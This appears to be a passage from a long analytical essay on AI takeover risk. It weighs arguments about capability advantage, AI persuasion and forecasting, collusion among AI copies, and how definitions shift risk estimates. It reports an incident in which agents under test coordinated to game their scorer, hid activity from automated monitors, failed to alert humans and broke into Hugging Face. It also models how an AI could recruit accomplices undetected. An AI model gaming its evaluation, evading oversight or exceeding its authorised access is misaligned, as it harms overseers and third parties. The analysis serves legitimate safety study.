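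Accusations of this kind are easy to turn on the accuser. The commenter on the 1879 post first suggested that, if arguments for AI doom aren't fundamentally technical, they look more like "raw intuition-backed reactions" to mechanical minds than tenable theories. Under criticism, he said his actual position was the simpler claim that technical details probably aren't what leads most believers to think doom more likely than not, which doesn't make those details irrelevant. A hostile reader could call the first claim a bailey and the second a motte. He said that people had read him uncharitably and that he was clarifying what he meant, and many defenders of the modest arguments would say the same.

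## How much power better-than-human performance brings

The modest arguments about takeover drop the claim that AI would be far more intelligent than humanity, but they still have to show that an AI's skills would let it take power. If a small lead over people in a few important skills brings great power, the case for catastrophe doesn't need the concept of superintelligence. It does need the concept if governments, companies and armies can withstand an AI with a small lead, because then only a vast lead is dangerous.

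A simple model shows how much turns on this. Let a be how many times better an AI is than its human opponents at the tasks that matter, and R how many times more they have of everything else, such as money, weapons, allies and legal rights. If better performance counts as aᵏ in a conflict, the AI wins when

aᵏ > R, or a > R^(1/k)

If people have 1,000 times as much of everything else, an AI must be 1,000 times better than they are to match them when k is 1, ten times better when k is 3, and a million times better when k is ½. Nobody knows what k is, and it surely differs between writing advertisements and fighting a war. So two people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about the danger because they assume different values of k.

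### Reasons to expect a small return

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues in detail for a low k. She doubts that being somewhat more capable than the most capable human would let an AI overpower humanity. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace thinks human power comes mostly from knowledge that people share and accumulate over generations, and much less from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a modern American of average intelligence who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob also benefits from banks, the internet and other ways of coordinating with millions of strangers.

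An AI slightly cleverer than any person would therefore be a slightly better contributor to a very large enterprise. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. If someone expects one such AI to invent better weapons than a whole society, Grace thinks they are wrong by a factor of roughly 100,000. An AI twice as clever as everyone else wouldn't get technology twice as good. It could earn more and buy a larger share of what is already for sale, though its owners would probably keep the earnings.

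Carlsmith also notes that an AI could meet his threshold by beating the best individuals at hacking or strategy without beating the best organisations, which divide up the work and use the best tools available, including other AIs.

Grace also looks at how much intelligence helps people. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. People also benefit from allies, money and a reputation for honesty, and an AI may have none of these.

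The earnings figures are less telling than they look, because wages measure what intelligence brings to people who cooperate and obey the law. In a direct contest, the return can be much higher. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player who is d points ahead can expect an average score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, which gives 0.99999. She accepts that competitive tasks leave a lot of room for AI to beat people. But chess players start with equal pieces, and AIs would begin a conflict with humanity owning almost nothing.

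Grace's argument also works much better against one AI than against many. She concedes that AIs are probably better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, so if those are the real sources of human power, AI may be at least as well placed to compete as the usual argument implies. She says greater intelligence won't produce anything like a society's achievements unless the AI is itself on the scale of a society, as Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be. So her argument still allows for AI to overpower people if it is vastly more capable than they are or if there are a vast number of copies.

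She makes an exception for work that depends on the few best people in a field. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, the first AI to solve a ten is only a little better than the best human, but it can do something that all of humanity can't. A takeover might depend on such a problem, for instance if one undiscovered flaw gave access to most of the world's servers. It might equally depend on thousands of ordinary jobs, such as running factories.

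Grace compares AI with corporations to test whether the argument for AI catastrophe would also wrongly predict catastrophe from corporations. Large companies pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, and nobody knows how to make their goals match the public's exactly. They cause real problems but haven't ended the world. Grace anticipates the obvious reply that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or talk to a journalist. She answers that anyone making the argument about AI should then state which such differences it relies on. That seems right, and it suggests that an AI's independence from human helpers matters at least as much as its intelligence. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

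### The checkpoints before extinction

Another argument for a small return also relies heavily on that independence. In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that even a superintelligent AI would have to get past several "checkpoints" before it could cause human extinction, and that people could anticipate each one. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the AI is better than humans at almost any cognitive task. If they are right, k is low even for a very large lead.

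They start from biology. When one species drives another to extinction, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment, and greater intelligence is not what decides the matter. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably cleverer than plants. Richards and colleagues then ask what an AI would need to do any of these things to us:

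- To compete with people for resources, it would have to do without them. Machines would need to run the mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, along with all the logistics in between.
- To hunt people, it would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to build and hand over.
- To change the climate, it would need a huge expansion of energy use, and people decide whether to build the power stations.

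Richards and colleagues think that until then, a superintelligence would recognise that it depends on people as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity.

This is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI that wants to survive suddenly causes human extinction. It is weaker against an AI that doesn't care about surviving, since that AI could release a pathogen without owning any mines. It is also weaker against permanent disempowerment, because an AI that needs human miners and engineers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to let them make the decisions.

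Dependence might also only postpone the conflict. By Bostrom's reasoning about the treacherous turn, an AI that knew it needed people would cooperate until it no longer needed them. The checkpoints would then protect people only if they stopped at one despite the AI's good behavior up to that point. Kulveit and colleagues would add that competition pushes companies to automate anyway. Richards and colleagues also consider an AI that persuades people to build the power stations or deploy the weapons for it. They recommend teaching the public about AI and building tools against manipulation, much as companies now train their staff to spot phishing emails. Whether that would be enough depends on how persuasive AI can become.

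### Forecasting

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They make the same prediction about talking people into doing things that go against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence removes, and that people are already close to the limit. Grace raises the same possibility when she discusses headroom, the room for doing better than people do. Nobody can do much better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses, and she guesses that most important tasks leave more room than that, though she doesn't think it obvious.

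AI forecasters are mostly language models with extra software that searches the news, gathers data and combines several estimates. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had worked on it alone for less than 150 hours. But the world's best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the contest covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, had already described such results as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

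Metaculus also runs a stricter test, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind because it uses a team of people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On the site's head-to-head score, the bots were behind by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring about 12 points below the professionals.

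A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. It also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI did no better than the market at predicting American interest rate decisions, something superforecasters have consistently done. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that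 its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. AI has caught up with trained people but hasn't meaningfully outperformed a team of them in a fair contest. The scores should stay roughly level if both are now near the limit of what anyone can foresee, but the bots should pull ahead within a few seasons if they are passing through the human level, as chess programs did.

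AI that is only as accurate as people can still bring an advantage, because it is much cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. FutureSearch has also let its AI bet on a prediction market when the AI's forecast differs from the market price, and a $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September. A developer at another forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and it is unclear how much of it came from AI. People own the winnings in both cases, as Grace would expect.

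Power over events also requires conditional forecasts, which are harder. Someone planning a takeover needs to know what would happen if they bribed an official or cut off a power supply, and being able to predict the next election helps little with that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts thought that AIs had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

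### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more favourable to AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

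AI changed people's opinions more than any group of human persuaders did. The table shows each group's average change in agreement, compared with the control group, and how much larger the AI's change was.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from an online tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
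| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of true claims did.

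This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas outside games like chess, because slowness seems to have been decisive in live conversation. Grace's version of the argument fits the result better. She also thinks that people with good tools may keep up with AI agents on large, unhurried tasks, but she expected agents to have a substantial advantage in rapid interaction with humans. The experiments didn't test people with tools, because the platform blocked copying and pasting. A canvasser who could paste in an AI's replies would presumably do as well as the AI, though the AI would then be doing the persuading.

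The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Neither result tests the prediction about self-interest. People sacrifice nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Donating to charity costs money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate voluntarily. A fair test would involve persuading someone to do something that clearly harms them, and researchers can hardly run such a test with high stakes. The prediction therefore remains open, but part of the intuition behind it,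 that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be, looks wrong for text conversations.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign that needs lasting support would have to keep talking to people and get them to listen. Participants in the experiments were paid for their time, but most voters won't spend 14 minutes debating a stranger.

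Hackenburg and colleagues find it hard to predict who would benefit. Influence could become more concentrated, because rich campaigns could replace their canvassers with AI, and AI companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. In all these cases, people would hold the power. An AI would gain power itself only if it could choose its own messages without its owner noticing.

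### Opponents who respond

Hacking doesn't require changing anyone's opinion for long, and AI has also improved at it quickly. In April 2026 an AI completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a computer network for the first time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and doesn't affect the others, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

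In a simulation, an attacker can start over. A real organisation that notices a failed attack may fix the flaw, change its passwords or disconnect the machine, which makes the second attempt harder. It may also notice a successful attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 within days of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws. A success rate in a test therefore measures k only for the first move.

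The same problem affects an AI that tries to recruit human accomplices, and here it is possible to see roughly how much a modest lead is worth. Let q be the chance that a person agrees to help and n the number of people the AI approaches. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, an AI that approaches 1,000 people has a 63% chance of finding an accomplice. If it is three times as persuasive, as in the donation experiment, the chance rises to 95%. But if 1% of the people it approaches tell the authorities, the chance that none of the 1,000 does is about 1 in 23,000.

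If the AI is more careful and approaches only 20 people, there is an 82% chance that nobody reports it. But its chance of finding an accomplice is then only 2%, or 6% if it becomes three times as persuasive. To have an even chance of finding one, it would have to be about 34 times as persuasive as it was at the start. A modest advantage in persuasion is therefore enough for an AI only if it doesn't have to stay hidden.

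How much detection matters depends on how the authorities respond. People report fraudulent emails all the time, but the fraud continues because each report looks like thousands of others and nobody can arrest the sender. An AI that asked strangers for small, ordinary favours might also continue for months despite being reported. One that asked for help with a weapon would probably attract more attention, and the police would have a human accomplice to question.

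## Whether many AI copies would act as one

An AI that needs accomplices may be able to rely on copies of itself instead of recruiting people. In his argument from 300 million copies, Karnofsky assumes that they would all be on the same side.

Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being willing to join a takeover. If a million copies decide independently, about 50,000 will join. If the copies are so alike that they all decide the same way, there is a 95% chance that none will join and a 5% chance that all of them will. The average number who join is 50,000 in both cases, but people might well survive an attack by 50,000 AIs if they had the other 950,000 available to help.

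### Reasons to expect copies to cooperate

A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training, and they largely determine how the model responds to an input. Copies with the same weights therefore have the same dispositions. If training gives a model a tendency to break rules to finish a task, every copy will have it, whereas a general planning a coup has to find out which of his soldiers would join.

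Copies also have practical advantages over human groups, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues explain in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinating AI could in principle deal with all the others directly. A human organisation with a million workers needs six levels of management if each manager can supervise ten people, and messages can get lost or distorted at each level.

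A few companies may also run most of the copies. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that, without international coordination, he expects one to five companies to dominate, because very large training runs and data centres bring such large returns. If each company ran a million copies of each of its one to three smartest AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. (His ranges allow for anything from one mind to fifteen.)

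Kokotajlo was talking about the concentration of power. He wants a democratic process to decide what values those minds have, and he didn't say that all ten would agree. If each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to join a takeover, there is a 40% chance that at least one is willing, but only about a 1 in 10 trillion chance that all ten are. The true chance that all ten are willing is probably much higher, because companies that train their models in similar ways may produce similar flaws.

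He also added the condition "if they're superintelligent". Ten models that only matched skilled people wouldn't decide almost everything just because each had a million copies. People would first have to give them control or lose it to them. So his remark supports the claim that copies would share values, but it doesn't show that copies of human-level models would be powerful.

### Reasons to expect copies to diverge

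Copies of an AI can have the same dispositions and still have incompatible goals. When two copies of Stockfish play each other, each tries to win even though its opponent is the same program. Copies share an aim if their goal concerns the state of the world, such as there being as many paperclips as possible, because then it doesn't matter which copy achieves it. If each copy's goal is to complete its own task or ensure its own survival, they may be rivals.

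Copies given different tasks can therefore work against each other. A bank might use one copy of a model to defend its network while a thief uses another to attack it. The two copies would receive different instructions and information, and if they could learn from experience, they might grow less alike over time.

Systems from rival developers have different weights, so one company's AI could monitor another's, much as Aschenbrenner expected. But this protects people only if some of those AIs are willing to side with humans.

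### Superintelligent services without a single agent

AI could also become extremely capable without any general agent in charge, as Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. A translation service, for example, could be far better than any human translator without having plans of its own. One of these services would be the development of new services, so AI could speed up its own development without a single program rewriting itself.

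Together, the services could eventually do almost anything at a superintelligent level. But Drexler denied that such a system is equivalent to one agent pursuing one goal. Even if each service rationally pursues its own objective, the whole collection need not have one. For example, a city's bakers, bus drivers and surgeons provide many different services but have no particular goal in common.

Drexler didn't consider this arrangement safe. The services could help malicious people or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also thought the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging needed further study. *Reframing Superintelligence* keeps the level and generality of ability in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but drops the assumption of a single unified agent.

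*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions of the model with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but doubts many of his conclusions. One dispute is whether people would want general agents at all. Drexler thought they offer no compelling advantage over services, but someone who wants to make money may prefer to give the whole job to one AI rather than buy twenty services and combine them.

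Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his account fitted reality quite well in the abstract, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. They complicate his account because a single model can translate, write software and give legal advice. Services that look separate to customers may therefore run on the same weights and share the same flaws.

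### Whether people could prevent collusion

Drexler also argued that people could readily prevent collusion among superintelligent "oracles", meaning AIs that only answer questions. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish AI.

Suppose people ask twenty systems to look for hidden dangers in a plan, and reward any system that finds one. If each has an independent 10% chance of exposing a danger that the others are hiding, the chance that all twenty keep quiet is

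0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If the twenty systems are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%. Adding more systems helps only if they differ in ways that affect their decisions, such as their training, their information or what they stand to gain.

The standard reply is that twenty systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if cooperating made them all better off. Relying on incentives designed by people would be rash, since the AIs might think of an arrangement nobody had foreseen. On this view, superintelligence would bring about unity, so the argument doesn't need to assume unity separately.

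But the reply assumes that the AIs would gain more from an alliance with one another than from one with people. A weaker AI might expect a stronger one to turn on it once people could no longer intervene, and so prefer to help people. To join other AIs, it would also have to trust them. Those who expect collusion think AIs would predict one another much better than people could predict them. This is quite plausible for copies of one model, but less so for systems from rival companies that keep their weights secret.

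### General ability from a network

Tomašev and colleagues of Google DeepMind think AGI may first appear as a network of agents. According to their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", no single agent would be an AGI, but each would have skills or tools that others lacked. For a financial report, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigned the work and wrote the summary.

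They expect such networks to grow largely because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper specialists. A network might become generally capable gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up work. It might not need a central coordinator. People might not notice that the network had become generally capable, because every agent they tested individually would still fall short of AGI.

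When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models couldn't reliably do software tasks that take a person three hours. Newer models can do much longer ones, which weakens the case that general ability requires many agents. The argument about cost still applies, since a cheaper specialist can be worth using even if a more general model could do the same job.

They compare these networks with companies and markets. A company can act as a unit on aims that differ from those of its employees. A market can solve problems that no trader could solve alone, but it has no plan. A network that resembled a market could still cause serious harm, much as trading programs from many companies did in the flash crash of 2010, but it wouldn't plot to take over the world.

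For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues don't think aligning each agent separately is enough. They would also regulate how agents trade with one another, monitor groups of agents for new abilities, and keep agent markets separate from the open internet and real financial systems.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of near-identical AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, according to METR's investigation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

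That is 58% of the agents on the board, but some of the others had stopped running before the attack began. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board at that point soon took part. But the 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had started. Many of the rest may never have found the board, and nobody knows how many would have joined if they had.

The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness, but the test's designers had unintentionally given many of them an impossible task. The agents looked for a general way to make the automated scorer accept a false success, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack when it was growing fastest. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access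 to it, while 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

Most of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

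### How far they coordinated

One agent did much to organise the others. It inherited notes from an earlier agent with the same task, divided the work into projects and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to that agent. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. After one accidentally impersonated another, they introduced a way of signing messages.

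Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Another agent invented one of these risky experiments but dropped out when its turn came because it thought the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

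Their coordination was often poor. Agents interfered with one another's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. METR thinks they reached several intermediate goals that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, but by 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped running by early 12 July, many at the same moment as a large number of other agents, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

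### What one incident can show

The communication, at least, wasn't a fluke. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but by the end of 8 July agents had created two more, and the agent that created the larger one didn't know about the other. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to do this since at least May.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often understood messages that seemed far too short for an outsider to follow. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have independently invented the same system of personal mailboxes. These observations fit the idea that similar weights make coordination easier.

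The agents may have cooperated for reasons other than their similar weights. A researcher told METR that their training had included collaboration in certain cases. They also faced a common obstacle, and one agent could succeed without another failing, unlike in a chess game between two programs. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same impossible task to models from different companies, or by giving identical copies a task that only one of them could pass.

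The incident is more discouraging about whether copies will report one another. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But METR found none that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of trying to alert someone, the chance that none would try would have been about 1 in 170,000. So either the chance was much lower than 1% or the agents' decisions weren't independent. Some said they had no way to report what they saw, which developers could change.

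The attack is much weaker evidence about whether copies would unite against humanity. METR found that when the agents tried to hide what they were doing, they were overwhelmingly hiding it from automated systems and only rarely from people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, investigator Ajeya Cotra calls the incident "a major warning shot". A reader of the piece offered a simpler explanation for the agents' behavior, which is that they were trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. This fits the evidence well, but it is only partly reassuring, since it means that hundreds of agents broke into a real company without any larger ambition.

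The investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them about an attack that copies of it had taken part in. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had proposed that full investigations, which could take weeks or months, cover both questions, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

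### Which arguments need unity

The assumption that many AIs would act as one is separate from the assumption that they would be superintelligent. Drexler describes AI abilities far above the human level without a common purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did pursue a common purpose, though they weren't superintelligent. Greater intelligence might make it easier for AIs to unite, because they could predict one another better and punish those that broke an agreement, but that is a claim about their behavior that doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence.

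Karnofsky's argument is the one that depends most on AI copies acting together. If a tenth of his 300 million copies attacked people and another tenth defended them, their numbers would cancel out, even if there were 3 billion copies. The attack on Hugging Face makes it more plausible that copies of one model would act together when they face the same obstacle. It provides no evidence about copies with conflicting aims or models from rival companies.

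If one superintelligence has no rivals, it would need no allies, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to assume that AIs would act as one. If several superintelligences arrived together, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a reason to think that none of them would side with people, or that any that did would lose.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require the AIs to cooperate, since people could lose control to many AIs that compete with one another. But misalignment must be common among them, and shared weights could make it so even if the copies never communicated. A million copies with the same flaw could all misbehave at once if the right conditions arose.

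The argument for gradual disempowerment depends least on AIs acting as one, because competition drives companies and governments to replace people with AI. If AIs could all agree to stop competing, they might even slow this process. Rivalry between AIs would therefore help people in Karnofsky's scenario but could harm them in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

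## Whether different definitions explain different risk estimates

The arguments so far concern AIs as different as one unstoppable machine, 300 million copies of a skilled worker, and an economy full of cheap software. People who give a single number for the risk rarely say which of these they have in mind. So when one person says 5% and another says 90%, they may be picturing different kinds of AI or disagreeing about what will happen.

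Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six steps, which makes it easier to see how changing a definition affects his estimate. The six probabilities multiply to about 5.1%.

Now suppose that someone wants to count only superintelligent systems. To keep things simple, assume that every superintelligence is also an APS system, and that only the first and fifth premises need new figures. (The new figures are illustrative, not Carlsmith's.) Superintelligence is harder to build, so the chance that it will be feasible by 2070 might be 40% instead of 65%. It is also harder to stop, so the chance that its power-seeking ends in permanent disempowerment might be 65% instead of 40%. This gives

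0.40 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The product is unchanged because two of its factors have swapped values. On these figures, all the risk in Carlsmith's estimate came from futures with superintelligence. But if the fifth premise stays at 40%, the product falls to about 3.2%, and the other 2 percentage points of his estimate come from futures in which people build APS systems but not superintelligence.

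| Fifth premise with superintelligence | Fifth premise with only weaker APS systems | Risk with superintelligence | Risk with only weaker APS systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 55% | 16% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Each row adds up to 5.1%, apart from rounding. Someone who counts only the risk from superintelligence could therefore report 3.2% while making the same predictions as Carlsmith.

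A stricter definition can still change a reader's estimate. A reader who thinks a misaligned superintelligence would almost always win might put the fifth premise at 95%. The risk from superintelligence alone is then 7.5%, which is more than Carlsmith's original total, so the reader must revise at least one of the other figures or accept a higher total. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute a different milestone for APS systems, and he notes that assuming sufficiently advanced systems would raise his numbers.

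It also matters whether an estimate assumes that the AI will exist. If all of Carlsmith's 5.1% comes from superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 40% chance of being feasible, then the risk given that it is feasible is about 13%. The same person could therefore truthfully give either 5% or 13% as the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of catastrophe only if somebody builds superintelligence, so 13% is the fairer comparison. The remaining disagreement is still very large, and different definitions of superintelligence do not explain it.

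### How wording changes forecasts of dates

Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Since 2016, AI researchers have answered survey questions about both "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

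*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. Their answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task, by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation, when machines can do every occupation, by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. In the 2016 survey, with 352 respondents, the difference was 77 years.

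Perhaps "task" makes people think of translating a page or writing a program, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a head teacher, whose responsibilities are hard to list. Whatever the reason, many of these researchers can't have had a settled view about when machines would outperform people. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

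More recent forecasts are much earlier. In July 2026, Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. The definitions explain most of this four-year difference, because the second question sets harder tests, such as assembling a complicated model car, which requires robotic as well as language skills.

The Forecasting Research Institute used another definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which requires AGI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

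The experts' date is about 17 years later than the Metaculus date for general AI. The different definitions might explain the gap, but so might the different forecasters. The institute's panel allows a clearer comparison because its experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their dates differed by only three years.

### Whether wording changes estimates of risk as much

AI Impacts also asked about extinction in more than one way. In one version of the question, it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In another, it asked how likely people's inability to control future advanced AI was to cause the same thing. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. But the median answers were 5% and 10%, respectively. According to Grace,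 between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

Wording can double the median estimate, which is a large effect for a survey and a good reason not to make much of the difference between 5% and 10%. But estimates vary far more between individuals. Those from Carlsmith's reviewers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

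These questions also varied the cause of the disaster but not the level of AI. Both versions let respondents decide how capable "future AI" would be. The answers show that people's estimates depend on wording, but not how the estimates would have changed if AI Impacts had specified superintelligence.

An older question comes a little closer, because it did specify a level. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes how the 2016 and 2019 surveys asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The answers are hard to compare with answers to a direct question about extinction, because they assume that the AI arrives and because a respondent could reasonably count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as extremely bad even if nobody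 died.

The severity of the outcome makes a bigger difference to the estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate was 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 12% for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and about 2.1%.

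The experts' estimate for catastrophe, the broader category, was 4 times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' was between 5 and 6 times theirs. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for catastrophe. Comparing the experts' figure for catastrophe with the superforecasters' figure for extinction would give a difference of more than thirtyfold. Comparing their answers to the same question would remove most of that difference, but a sixfold or eightfold disagreement would remain.

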